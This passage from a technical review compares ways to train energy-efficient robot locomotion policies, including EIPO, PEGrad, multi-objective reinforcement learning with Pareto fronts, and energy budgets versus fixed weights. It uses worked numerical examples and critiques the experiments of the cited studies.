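Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, or EIPO, handles the unknown best score by training a second policy on the task alone. Chen, Hong and colleagues developed it in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) for exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for visiting unfamiliar states. These bonuses help in games where points are hard to find but distract the agent when points are easy to find. Across 61 Atari games, EIPO had an estimated 65 percent chance of beating an agent trained on the score alone, compared with 49 percent for a fixed bonus weight.

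Mahankali and colleagues replaced the exploration bonus with an energy term and trained a simulated Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the main policy and the task-only policy in simulation.
2. Update the main policy to increase α × (task return) − (energy cost), where α is a Lagrange multiplier.
3. Update the task-only policy to increase its task return.
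4. Raise α if the main policy's task return is lower than the task-only policy's, and reduce it if it is higher.

As with a task floor, 1/α acts as the energy weight, so when the main policy falls behind, α rises and energy counts for less. (The paper prints the update for α with the opposite sign, which would make energy count for more when the main policy falls behind. This is probably a misprint.)

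Both policies are still learning, so the main policy can overtake the task-only policy. When it does, α falls, which gives energy more weight. If the task-only policy were the best possible, the main policy could never beat it and α would never fall.

The team compared EIPO with PPO at nine fixed energy weights from 0 to 0.02, training each version three times. The robot had to move across flat ground at least as fast as a commanded speed of up to 1 metre per second. EIPO earned a higher task reward than PPO at every weight and used less energy than PPO trained without an energy term. Compared with PPO at a tuned weight of 0.005, EIPO used more energy at low speeds and about the same at high speeds, as expected if the task comes first.

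On ground with up to 15 centimetres of roughness, EIPO matched PPO's task reward at low speeds and clearly exceeded it above 0.4 metres per second. It also used less energy per metre than PPO at the tuned weight. In a third task, the robot had to run straight ahead as fast as possible:

| Training method | Peak speed in simulation (m/s) |
|---|---|
| EIPO | 2.86 |
| PPO, energy weight 0 | 2.12 |
| PPO, 0.0001 | 1.55 |
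| PPO, 0.0002 | 1.49 |
| PPO, 0.0005 | 1.58 |
| PPO, 0.001 | 1.64 |
| PPO, 0.002 | 1.58 |
| PPO, 0.005 | 1.62 |
| PPO, 0.01 | 1.45 |
| PPO, 0.02 | 1.37 |

With PPO, the smallest energy weight cut the peak speed by more than a quarter, but a weight 100 times larger cut it by only another 0.1 metres per second. This does not look like a steady trade-off between speed and energy, and training probably got stuck in slow gaits. PPO without an energy term cannot have found the fastest policy either, because EIPO found a much faster one. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that EIPO did better because it adjusts the energy weight during training.

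Their last simulated task combined forward, sideways and turning commands and got harder during training. PPO with only a task reward and an energy term performed poorly. EIPO with the same two terms did about as well overall as PPO with a standard reward of many hand-chosen terms. EIPO was better at fast forward running and worse at fast turning, and it used similar or less energy. The team also had to end training episodes whenever the robot drew more than 800 watts in a single step, because such peaks would have triggered the real robot's emergency stop. Putting energy second does not prevent short bursts of very high power, so a robot may need a separate limit for them.

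On the real robot, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating when the run ended, while the PPO policy reached about 1.5. The comparison somewhat favours EIPO because the PPO policy was trained with a weight of 0.01, one of the slowest settings in the table. The policies trained without an energy term were faster in simulation, but the team judged them unsafe to deploy. The team reported speeds for the real robot but not energy use.

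EIPO still needs a starting weight. Mahankali and colleagues used 0.005 on flat ground and for the combined commands, but 0.0002 on rough ground and for top speed, a 25-fold difference. They do not report how much the starting value matters. In the original Atari experiments, Chen and colleagues used one starting multiplier for all 61 games, but their gains were less consistent with a different exploration bonus. They suggest that the best starting value and step size may depend on the secondary reward. EIPO may need less tuning than a fixed weight, but the robot experiments don't show that it needs none. It also has to train and simulate a second policy.

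### Removing the part of an energy update that affects the task

Peri and colleagues' method, Projecting Energy Gradients or PEGrad, needs only one policy. A policy network contains many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves a goal fastest. PEGrad computes one gradient g for the task and another, e, for lowering energy use. It then removes the part of e that points along or against g, which is called projection:

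e′ = e − (g·e / g·g) × g

update = g + min(1, ‖g‖/‖e′‖) × e′

Here g·e is the dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The second formula shortens the energy part whenever it is longer than the task gradient.

Suppose the network has two parameters, the task gradient is (1, 0) and the energy gradient is (−3, 4). Their plain sum is (−2, 4), which moves the first parameter in the wrong direction and harms the task. For the projection, g·e is −3 and g·g is 1, so

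e′ = (−3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

This vector has length 4, while the task gradient has length 1. PEGrad therefore shortens the vector to (0, 1), and the update is (1, 1). The first parameter changes by as much as it would without an energy goal.

The protection is only *first-order*, meaning it relies on the task score changing in a straight line. Over larger steps, the score usually curves. Suppose changing the two parameters by x and y changes the score by x − y²/2. The task gradient at the start is still (1, 0), but moving the second parameter now lowers the score. The table shows the result of multiplying each update by a step size of 0.2.

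| Update | Change in parameters | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|
| Task gradient only, (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) | +0.20 |
| Plain sum, (−2, 4) | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.72 |
| Projection without shortening, (1, 4) | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.12 |
| PEGrad, (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | +0.18 |

In this example, projection alone still lowers the score, and the shortening prevents this. PEGrad would also lower the score with a step size above 2. Qiu and colleagues show that, for methods of this type, a step in direction d cannot lower the score if the step size is at most 2(g·d)/(L‖d‖²), where g is the score's gradient and L bounds how quickly that gradient changes. Here L is 1, so the limit is 1 for PEGrad's update and about 0.12 for the unshortened one.

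PEGrad's energy update can never be longer than the task gradient, so it also shrinks to zero when the task gradient does. If a robot performs its task perfectly but wastes energy, the task gradient is zero and PEGrad stops reducing energy use, even though the robot could use less without doing the task worse. In practice, random variation in the training data keeps the estimated task gradient from reaching zero, but the estimate is then mostly noise, so projection does little to protect the task.

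The optimizer can also weaken the protection. PEGrad passes its update to a standard optimizer, which was Adam in the simulated benchmarks. Adam scales each parameter's change according to the size of that parameter's recent gradients. This unequal scaling changes the direction of the update, so the energy part may no longer be at right angles to the task gradient.

Qiu and colleagues extend projection to longer lists of ranked goals. Their method looks for the update closest to the gradient of the lowest-ranked goal that doesn't worsen any higher-ranked goal, to first order. In the example with two parameters, this would be (0, 4), which saves energy but makes no progress on the task. To keep training from getting stuck, the software draws a random number before each update and uses only that many goals from the top of the list. With two goals, about half the updates would follow the task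 gradient alone.

They tested this with a simulated agent that had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a target, in that order of priority. With the random draw, the agent managed all three. Without it, the agent overemphasized the target early in training and failed to avoid the obstacle. None of their experiments involved energy.

### How much PEGrad saves

Peri and colleagues tested PEGrad on ten simulated tasks, six with four-legged bodies and four with a humanoid robot, training each policy three times. On average, policies trained with PEGrad used 64 percent less energy, measured as the sum of absolute torques, than policies from standard training, with similar task scores. However, the standard policies had no energy penalty on the four-legged tasks and only the benchmark's default penalties on the humanoid ones, so a fixed energy weight might achieve much of the same saving.

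The team therefore compared PEGrad with a sweep of fixed weights: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. On four of the six four-legged tasks, PEGrad reached a combination of score and energy use beyond the best trade-offs in the sweep. This is better evidence for the method, but the weights were mostly a factor of ten apart, so one in between might have come closer to PEGrad. The results are also somewhat uncertain because each setting had only three runs.

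Peri and colleagues also tested an adaptation of PCGrad, an earlier projection method designed for goals of equal importance. The adapted rule projects the energy gradient only when it conflicts with the task gradient, and it never shortens the result. In the worked example, it gives the update (1, 4). Robots trained with this rule lost much of the task score on several four-legged tasks and scored almost nothing on the four humanoid tasks, where the robot fell over with little effort. Peri and colleagues suspect that the lack of a limit on the energy update caused these failures, which fits the calculation above.

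The real-world test compared PEGrad on a Unitree Go2 robot with a policy that had a tuned torque penalty. While walking at a commanded 0.5 metres per second, the robot drew about 20 percent less current with PEGrad than with the torque-penalty policy and 13 percent less than with the manufacturer's controller. While standing, it drew 6 percent more current with PEGrad than with the torque-penalty policy but applied 3 percent less torque, so there was no clear gain. In two further trials on each outdoor surface, it drew about 25 percent less current with PEGrad than with the torque-penalty policy on concrete and 8 percent less on grass.

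The projection may not explain all of the energy saved in walking. The comparison policy was penalized for squared torque, while PEGrad minimized absolute torque. The team also chose the weight of that penalty based on task reward, and a larger weight might have saved more energy. Current varied between walks, averaging 7.04 ± 0.90 for the comparison policy and 5.65 ± 0.45 for PEGrad in the units reported. Outdoors, the robot sometimes walked more slowly than commanded, which can reduce the current without reducing the energy used per metre.

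### Are any savings free?

Strict ranking saves energy only if some policies use less of it without doing the task worse. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) carefully tested this in *LoComposition*. They trained a simulated Go2 to follow speed commands over stairs, slopes and rough ground, with 12 runs for each version below. *Cost of transport* is the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled, measured here on flat ground. A higher terrain level means the robot could cross harder ground.

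| Training setup | Speed error (m/s) | Terrain level | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward with many terms | 0.22 | 3.0 | 0.64 |
| Task reward and hardware limits | 0.17 | 3.72 | 1.18 |
| The same, plus an energy term | 0.19 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| With the energy term but no terrain map | 0.54 | 1.4 | Walked too little to measure |

The version with hardware limits and an energy term used 56 percent less energy than the version with the conventional reward, and did at least as well on both task measures.

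The energy saving was even larger, at 76 percent, when compared with the version without an energy term, but the terrain level fell from 3.72 to 3.11. The version without the term crossed harder ground using a bounding gait that consumed a lot of energy, and a designer who strictly ranked the task first would have to keep that version. A designer who only required level 3 could choose the efficient robot.

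The two measurements come from different terrain, so some of the energy saving might still be possible without hurting task performance. A robot could in principle trot on flat ground and bound only where obstacles require it. Kordos and colleagues gave their robot a terrain map so that it could spend energy selectively, and the last row shows how much the map mattered. But a fixed energy weight still discourages climbs that use a lot of energy. Their experiment doesn't show whether a ranked method could have matched the bounding robot's terrain level while keeping energy use low on flat ground.

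In some experiments, an energy term improved the task score. Mahankali and colleagues found that adding one improved PPO's poor performance on rough ground. Peri and colleagues found that a simulated humanoid learned to walk and run faster in training, both with PEGrad and with a fixed weight of 0.1. On the real Go2, a policy trained without an energy penalty took large jumps and could not complete a 3.7-metre walk.

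As with H-EARS, these gains must come from better training or, on a real robot, from behaviour that transfers better from the simulator. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that low-energy movement makes exploration easier or makes it clearer which actions led to a reward.

Gábor and colleagues found a similar effect in tic-tac-toe in 1998. One program learned only to win or draw, while another also learned to finish quickly, as a lower priority. Against opponents that made some or all of their moves at random, the two-goal program avoided defeat in 96 to 100 percent of the possible games, and the single-goal program in 74 to 76 percent. The two-goal program also won in about 3.3 moves instead of 4.2. Its second goal made untried moves look attractive, so it explored more of the game. The single-goal program did about as well once it had a separate method of exploring.

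This matters for EIPO, which uses the task-only policy as its standard. If training on the task alone works badly, that standard is too low, and the main policy can satisfy the constraint while performing far below what the robot could achieve.

### Policies that exploit the energy measure

Ranking the task first protects only what the task score measures. If the score depends on speed alone, a policy can save energy through any posture or gait that maintains speed, and neither EIPO nor PEGrad will prevent this.

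Peri and colleagues saw this in early experiments with the Go2. One policy made the robot stand as tall as possible. Straighter legs can support the body with less torque, but they left the joints little room to move, so the robot took short, rapid steps to keep up its speed. Another policy walked on two legs and dragged the other two. When the team added a term that rewarded symmetrical movement, the robot learned to hop. Some of these gaits were unsafe or impossible on the real robot, although they followed the speed command and used little torque in simulation.

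A different energy measure might discourage one of these gaits and allow others. A penalty on mechanical power, for example, would discourage the fast joint movement of rapid steps, but it would not reward holding the body with less torque. The simulated humans described earlier made a similar saving, under a measure based on muscle activity, by resting on their overextended knees.

Kordos and colleagues show that such a policy can depend heavily on other limits. When they removed the limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities but kept the energy term, the robot exploited errors in the simulator. It exceeded one limit in about 53 percent of time steps and the others less often. Its cost of transport rose to 1.53, which was higher than when the robot was trained with the limits and no energy term.

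Training the main task first can partly protect it from the energy objective. Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, first train a low-level policy to follow commands for speed and gait, with no extra energy term. They then freeze it and train a second policy that chooses settings such as body height and step frequency every half second. The second policy's reward favors low energy use relative to speed and adds 0.002 times the low-level policy's reward over the same half second. The added term is meant to prevent crouching and other poor movement that saves energy. Low energy use and good movement still compete in a weighted sum, but the second policy can choose only among gaits that the first has learned to carry out.

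For the real Go2, Peri and colleagues added a reward for moving like the manufacturer's controller, based on recordings of the robot standing and walking. They also suggest ranking several goals and applying PEGrad at each level, with a separate network to predict each goal. A designer could then rank a normal gait below the speed command but above energy use, so that dragging two legs to save energy would conflict with a higher-ranked goal.

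## Keeping the goals separate and choosing afterwards

Weights, limits and rankings all require the designer to decide how important energy use is before training shows what the robot can do. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns a set of policies that balance the task and energy use differently, and a person picks one after seeing how each performs.

In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue for this approach. Usually an engineer guesses a reward, trains a policy, watches it and adjusts the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. This process may miss a much better policy. It also leaves the engineer making a decision that belongs to others, such as the government that has to balance flood risk against water supply at a reservoir.

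The right balance can also change after training. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that fast movement may be preferable when energy is abundant and careful movement when it is scarce. A robot with several policies can switch between them as its battery runs down, while a robot trained with one fixed weight would need retraining.

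Separate goals also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. With a single reward, its estimates might show only that swerving would have lowered the total reward by 3.451. Separate estimates for each goal might show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 percent. The owner can then judge whether the robot misjudged that risk or gave it too much importance.

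The data-centre study by Raj and colleagues shows how seeing the options helps a designer choose. They trained controllers with many combinations of their two scaling factors, plotted running time against energy and picked a controller at the bend in the curve. The table compares that controller with fixed power limits on a real processor, with each result averaged over ten runs.

| Power limit | Running time (seconds) | Energy (kilojoules) |
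|---|---|---|
| Highest allowed | 245 | 61.0 |
| Set by the chosen controller | 261 | 48.2 |
| Lowest allowed | 501 | 47.5 |

The chosen controller saves 21 percent of the energy and takes 6.5 percent longer. The lowest limit saves only another 1.5 percent and nearly doubles the running time. Few operators who saw these figures would accept the lowest limit, but a weight set in advance could lead to it.

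### A gait that no weight selects

In multi-objective learning, the agent receives a *vector reward*, a list with one number for each goal, such as task points and the negative of the energy used. A *utility function* turns the list of returns into one number that expresses how much a person values the outcome. The weighted sum task − λ × energy is a linear utility function.

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Hayes and colleagues use *convex hull* for the set of policies that are best under at least one choice of weights. With positive weights, every policy on the hull is also on the Pareto front, but the front may include policies that are not on the hull.

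Suppose the robot from the earlier examples can also jog, for a score of 75 and an energy use of 65:

| Policy | Task | Energy | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0 | 10 | above 3 |
| Walk | 60 | 30 | between 0.67 and 3 |
| Jog | 75 | 65 | never |
| Run | 100 | 90 | below 0.67 |

Jogging earns 15 more points than walking and uses 35 more units of energy, so it has a higher return than walking only if λ is below 15/35, or about 0.43. It earns 25 fewer points than running and uses 25 fewer units, so it has a higher return than running only if λ is above 1. No value of λ meets both conditions, so jogging never has the highest return. Neither alternative dominates jogging, though, because walking scores less and running uses more energy. On a graph of score against energy, jogging lies below the straight line from walking to running.

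A robot that ran in seven of every twelve episodes and walked in the other five would also use 65 units on average, but it would score 83. Jogging is therefore useful only if mixing the two is unacceptable. For example, if the battery holds 70 units per episode, the robot cannot run, and jogging gives the highest score. Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object to a treatment policy that picks medicines at random. Where mixing is acceptable, they cite a proof that the policies on the hull are enough, because mixtures of them are at least as good as every other policy on the front.

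A nonlinear utility function can select jogging. The *Tchebycheff* utility selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. The ideal point combines the best value of each goal, here 100 points for 10 units of energy. Suppose each missing point counts as 2 and each extra unit of energy as 1. Walking then has a shortfall of 80 on points and 20 on energy, running 0 and 80, and jogging 50 and 55. Jogging is selected because its largest shortfall is 55, compared with 80 for the other two. If mixing is allowed, running in three of every seven episodes and walking in the rest does better, with both shortfalls at about 46.

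This also avoids a weakness of linear weights, under which a mixture of walking and running can never score higher than the better of the two. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) study a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff utility and prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, each set of positive weights selects exactly one combination of average returns. As long as no weight is close to zero, a small change in the weights changes that combination only slightly, whereas with linear weights it can change abruptly.

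### Repeating training with different weights

The simplest way to get a set of policies is to train one for each of many weights, as Aractingi and colleagues did with the Solo12 robot. Many of these runs can be redundant. In the example, every weight between 0.67 and 3 produces walking.

A designer can avoid some of this waste by choosing each new weight based on earlier results. Once training has found walking and running, the most informative weight to try next is 0.67, where the two tie with a return of 40. If no other policy has a higher return there, none will be best at any weight between those that produced walking and running, so the designer can skip that range.

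Evenly spread weights can also produce policies that are clustered together. Hayes and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated reservoir with 30 random weightings of flood risk and water supply, and most of the controllers produced nearly the same result. A single run of a method that rewards variety among its policies gave a more even spread.

Designers can also start from policies they already have. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) builds a front from specialists each trained on a single goal, reusing their networks and stored experience.

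### One policy that takes the preference as an input

A *preference-conditioned* policy receives the weights along with the state, so one network can cover the whole range. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe how to train one with PPO:

1. Draw a set of weights for each episode, such as 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for saving energy.
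2. Run the policy with these weights as part of its input.
3. Update the policy as in PPO with a multiplier, with a separate advantage for each goal, but combine the advantages using the episode's weights. The network that predicts future returns also receives these weights.

After training, the user can change the weights at any time. When the team changed them halfway through a game of Tetris, the agent soon began rotating pieces much more often. Similarly, a robot could raise the weight on energy as its battery empties.

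These weights still depend on the units of each reward. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) avoids this by expressing preferences as limits on how much each goal can influence a policy update. In one test, a simulated humanoid had to run fast while keeping its actions small.

### Searching with a population of policies

Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, train many policies side by side and repeatedly decide which are worth more training:

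1. Start with several random policies and train each briefly with a different weight.
2. From past training, estimate how much each policy would improve on each goal if it trained further with a given weight. The estimate is a simple S-shaped curve, on the assumption that more weight on a goal brings more improvement, up to a limit.
3. Pick the pairs of policy and weight that should improve the set most.
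4. Train those pairs in parallel with PPO, keep every policy that no other dominates, and return to step 2.

At the end, the software groups policies with similar network parameters into families. Averaging the parameters of neighbouring policies within a family produces intermediate policies, whose results were within 1 percent of the target on most tasks.

Hu and Luo (2024) argue in *PA2D-MORL* that the predictions may be inaccurate, and they replace them with a calculation. For each policy, they choose the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. In the earlier gradient projection example, the task gradient was (1, 0) and the energy gradient was (−3, 4). Their shortest combination is seven eighths of the first plus one eighth of the second, or (0.5, 0.5), which improves both goals at the same rate. If the shortest combination is zero, no small change improves both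 goals, and the policy may already be on the front. Hu and Luo report better and more stable results than the prediction method on seven simulated tasks.

### Results on speed and energy

Four of the seven benchmark tasks that Xu and colleagues designed pair forward speed with energy efficiency. According to Hu and Luo, the speed reward is speed plus a bonus for staying upright, and the efficiency reward is a constant minus the sum of squared actions, plus the same bonus. "Energy efficiency" here therefore means small control signals, a measure with the drawbacks described earlier.

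Researchers usually compare sets of policies by *hypervolume*, the area on a graph that the set dominates, measured from a poor reference point. If the reference point is a score of 0 and 100 units of energy, standing, walking and running cover an area of 4,600. Jogging adds 375, or 8 percent, even though a mixture of walking and running would be better than jogging. If the reference point is at 200 units of energy instead, jogging adds only 2.6 percent. A second measure, *sparsity*, is based on the squared gaps between neighbouring policies, and lower is better.

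The table compares the prediction method with separate training at preset weights, using the same amount of simulation and averaging over six runs.

| Task | Gain in hypervolume | Sparsity lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 2% | 36 |
| Swimmer, a snake-like body | 10% | 4 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | 16% | 18 |
| Humanoid | 31% | 24 |

Most of the benefit on HalfCheetah comes from filling gaps between policies, while on Humanoid the front also moves well outward. On Walker2d, however, the method missed the fastest policies, which a rival method found. Reaching them required a long period of training with little improvement, so the predictions directed training elsewhere.

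Yang and colleagues recently trained a preference-conditioned policy on recorded runs from six simulated tasks, most of which involve speed and energy. The policy learns first from a large, uneven collection, then from the recordings with the best trade-offs. With 30 percent of the data removed to leave some preferences uncovered, the policy had a higher hypervolume than the previous best method in 11 of 12 tests on expert recordings. Across all 36 comparisons, the median improvement was about 1 percent in hypervolume and 29 percent in sparsity. Yang and colleagues note that the quality of the recordings limits the hypervolume. Kubo and colleagues' agent, which learns by acting in the simulator rather than from recordings, had the best average hypervolume rank among recent methods on eight tasks.

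### What a set of policies costs

Training many policies takes more computation than training one, although the difference matters less as simulators get faster. *MO-Playground* (2026) uses graphics processors to approximate Pareto fronts within minutes, 26 to 271 times faster than older methods on ordinary processors. The extra computation from adding goals is harder to offset. Yang and colleagues point out that sampling 100 values along each of n goals takes 100ⁿ points, or a million for three goals.

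A single network needs less training than several separate ones, but it has to learn behaviours that may conflict. On Walker2d, Xu and colleagues found four separate families of policies with different gaits. A general policy, briefly retrained for each weight, reached less than half the hypervolume of their full set. Fu and colleagues and Bohez and colleagues also found that their robots used more energy at high speeds under one general policy than under specialized ones. However, *PCHC* (2026) reports that a preference-conditioned humanoid policy was as effective as policies trained for fixed preferences. With separate policies, the robot may also have to change gait abruptly when it switches from one family to another.

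A conditioned policy may also fail to follow the preference it receives. De las Heras Molins and colleagues measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether raising the weight on a goal raised its return. The results in Tetris were good, at 0.70 to 0.87. In a version of Snake, one of the three goals scored −0.66, so the agent tended to do worse on it as its weight rose. The usual scores do not measure this. Plain PPO, which ignores the preference, had a higher hypervolume than the conditioned agent in two of the three games because its policies were better. A designer who plans to lower a robot's energy use by changing an input should therefore test that the input has this effect.

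Someone still has to choose one of the policies. With a handful, a person can compare scores and energy use directly. For larger sets, Hayes and colleagues describe software that has the user compare pairs of outcomes and estimates a utility function from the answers.

### Applying a task floor to the finished set

A designer can set a minimum score, discard every policy below it, and take the one that uses the least energy among the rest. Hu and Luo point out that safety limits can work the same way. Changing the minimum score requires no new training. In the example, a minimum of 70 rules out standing and walking, leaving jogging as the best choice at 65 units of energy. If the set came from a sweep over λ, it would not contain jogging, and the designer would have to choose running, which uses 90 units. For Solo12, a maximum speed error of 0.1 metres per second would select the policy with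 a weight of 1.

Here too, the floor has to apply to the real task score, which in the benchmarks excludes the bonus for staying upright. The scores are also averages, and someone who cares about the result of each episode needs a different utility function from someone who cares about the long-run average.

Measurement errors matter more when there are many policies to choose from. Suppose 20 policies each have a true average of 68, just below a floor of 70, and the measured averages have a standard error of 2 points. Each policy has about a 16 percent chance of appearing to pass, and the chance that at least one does is 97 percent. If these policies use less energy than those that really meet the floor, the designer will almost certainly pick one whose true average is below it.

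Hayes and colleagues warn against relying on the return estimates from training, which can be biased as well as noisy. They recommend testing the policies separately and thoroughly before choosing one. In the example, running sixteen times as many test episodes would cut the standard error to half a point, so a policy with a true average of 68 would almost never pass.

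## Do constraints do better than a well-chosen weight?

Once a multiplier stops changing, it acts as a fixed energy weight, so using its final value from the start would have given the robot the same problem. Yet Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report that budgets clearly beat fixed weights on simulated underwater vehicles and a humanoid robot.

A budget might produce combinations of score and energy use that no weight can, or it might reach a good combination with less searching and fewer failed training runs. Theory mostly rules out new combinations, so the dispute is about whether a budget reduces searching and failed runs.

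### Weights and limits reach nearly the same policies

The *duality gap* is the difference between the best bound that any weight gives and what the best policy achieves. In the earlier example with a task floor of 70, both were 45 units of energy, so the gap was zero. If the robot could not mix walking and running, it would have to run in every episode and use 90 units, so the gap would be 45.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero if all rewards and costs are bounded, some policy meets every limit with room to spare, and policies can choose actions at random in any proportions.

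The proof is based on the share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. Score and energy are both sums over these pairs, weighted by the time shares, so blending the time shares of two policies blends their scores and energy use in the same proportions. For every such blend, there is a single policy with those time shares. The achievable combinations of score and energy therefore form a convex region. At each point on the region's edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line is an energy weight, so weights and limits trace the same Pareto front.

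A neural network cannot represent every random policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap then grows at most in proportion to the network's approximation error times 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. They acknowledge that commonly used networks output only the average action and sometimes its spread. Such a network cannot choose randomly between a walking step and a running step.

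Jogging scored 75 for 65 units of energy, and no weight selected it. A multiplier will not select it either, because each round of training maximizes a weighted sum. A penalty that starts only at the limit can select it. Jogging beats both walking and running if the robot has to use one gait and loses more than 1 point for each unit of average energy above 65.

The equivalence has exceptions. Even at the right weight, the best policy under a limit can tie with others that break the limit, as in the example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. The gap can also reopen if the policy must meet its limit in the worst of several possible environments, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a small example.

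Wang and colleagues agree that a budget changes how a designer selects the trade-off but not which trade-offs are reachable. The theorem also assumes that training solves or nearly solves each weighted problem, which real training often fails to do.

### Twelve tests with underwater vehicles

Wang and colleagues simulated a vehicle with six thrusters, a version with eight, and a hybrid air-and-water vehicle with tilting propellers. Each had to hold a position and follow a figure of eight, a circle and a spiral. For each vehicle and task, the team trained one policy on the task reward alone, one with an added reward for small actions, and one with a budget on average power. All three policies used the same network, task reward and amount of training.

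| Task and vehicle | Task reward only | Fixed effort reward | Power budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position, six thrusters | 2,196 W, 80% | 1,935 W, 72% | 1,636 W, 79% |
| Hold position, eight thrusters | 1,612 W, 100% | 1,544 W, 99% | 1,103 W, 100% |
| Hold position, hybrid | 1,908 W, 71% | 2,029 W, 18% | 751 W, 56% |
| Figure of eight, six thrusters | 2,054 W, 71% | 2,027 W, 72% | 1,664 W, 92% |
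| Figure of eight, eight thrusters | 1,893 W, 100% | 2,165 W, 100% | 1,448 W, 100% |
| Figure of eight, hybrid | 2,049 W, 96% | 2,061 W, 98% | 1,041 W, 99% |
| Circle, six thrusters | 2,255 W, 35% | 2,121 W, 48% | 1,746 W, 45% |
| Circle, eight thrusters | 2,118 W, 98% | 2,316 W, 97% | 1,720 W, 95% |
| Circle, hybrid | 2,341 W, 96% | 2,265 W, 98% | 1,092 W, 98% |
| Spiral, six thrusters | 2,141 W, 52% | 2,212 W, 47% | 1,558 W, 59% |
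| Spiral, eight thrusters | 1,912 W, 99% | 2,243 W, 100% | 1,645 W, 100% |
| Spiral, hybrid | 2,378 W, 99% | 2,105 W, 97% | 834 W, 100% |

The percentages are success rates. The budget gave the lowest power in every row, 14 to 65 percent below the policy trained on the task alone, and in nine rows its success rate was at least as high. But the tracking error of the vehicle with eight thrusters rose by a third to a half on all three paths, for example from 6 to 9 centimetres on the figure of eight.

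The trade-off was hardest when the hybrid had to hold position. The budget cut power by 61 percent, but success fell from 71 to 56 percent. The policy trained with the fixed effort reward used more power than the task-only policy and succeeded only 18 percent of the time. The effort reward raised power in half of the table's rows.

The effort reward is a poor substitute for a well-chosen energy weight, though. It equals w × exp(−‖a‖), where ‖a‖ is the size of the action and w is the weight, so it doesn't measure power. Suppose a vehicle has eight thrusters whose thrust is proportional to the command. Running them all steadily at half strength earns 0.24w per step. Switching them all between full strength and off, with equal time at each, gives the same average thrust but earns an average of 0.53w per step. The switching also uses about 50 percent more power, because power is proportional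 to roughly thrust^1.6.

Wang and colleagues recognize that smaller actions do not necessarily use fewer watts, but they also credit the adaptive multiplier for the savings. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the policy with the budget had both a better energy measure and an adaptive weight, and they did not test a fixed weight on watts. They compare the budget with only one effort weight and do not give its value. They also do not give the budgets, so readers cannot check how closely the policies kept to them.

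Wang and colleagues report ten test episodes per policy, which can produce only success rates that are multiples of 10 percent, yet they also report rates of 71 and 56 percent. A hundred episodes would fit every success rate in the table. If they ran a hundred, the drop from 71 to 56 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is probably real. With ten episodes, the standard error would be about 21 points. The power savings on the hybrid are much larger than the variation between episodes, but the team reports no repeated training runs and did not test a physical vehicle.

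### Nine weights that failed on a small humanoid

Huang and colleagues offer stronger evidence, because they tried many weights and penalized the same quantity that their budget limited. They trained BRUCE, a robot 70 centimetres tall and weighing 4.8 kilograms, to walk at 0.1 metres per second. They measured energy as the sum of absolute mechanical power over the leg joints and set a budget of 60 joules for a 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 watts. Another constraint kept the movements of the left and right legs symmetrical.

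For comparison, they trained ordinary PPO with nine energy weights between 0.001 and 0.1. None worked well. Small weights hardly reduced energy use, and large ones made the robot fall often. With the budget, energy use settled at the limit and the robot stayed upright for almost the whole episode. These results are averages over ten random seeds, far more than most of the robot studies described so far used.

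The team also compared four ways of enforcing the limits:

- PPO with a multiplier met both limits and converged fastest.
- P3O, which charges a fixed price only above the limit, met both but needed more training.
- IPO broke the energy limit with a barrier coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 10 it kept to the limit, but episodes became shorter.
- CRPO, which switches between improving the reward and reducing a cost, met the limits but trained unstably.

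P3O succeeded with a penalty coefficient that never changed during training, so an adaptive multiplier was not essential. A fixed penalty could work as long as it stopped applying once the robot was within its budget.

On the real robot, Huang and colleagues chose runs with similar speeds, about 0.12 metres per second. Average motor power over ten runs was 1.75 watts with the budget, 3.91 with PPO and 9.12 with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the robot. PPO therefore used 2.2 times as much power as the policy with the budget, and model predictive control used 5.2 times as much. The paper reports higher ratios, about 2.3 and 6, based on cumulative energy in single runs. In three simulators, PPO used only 1.3 to 1.8 times as much power as the policy with the budget, so part of the advantage on the real robot may come from a gait that transferred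 better from simulation.

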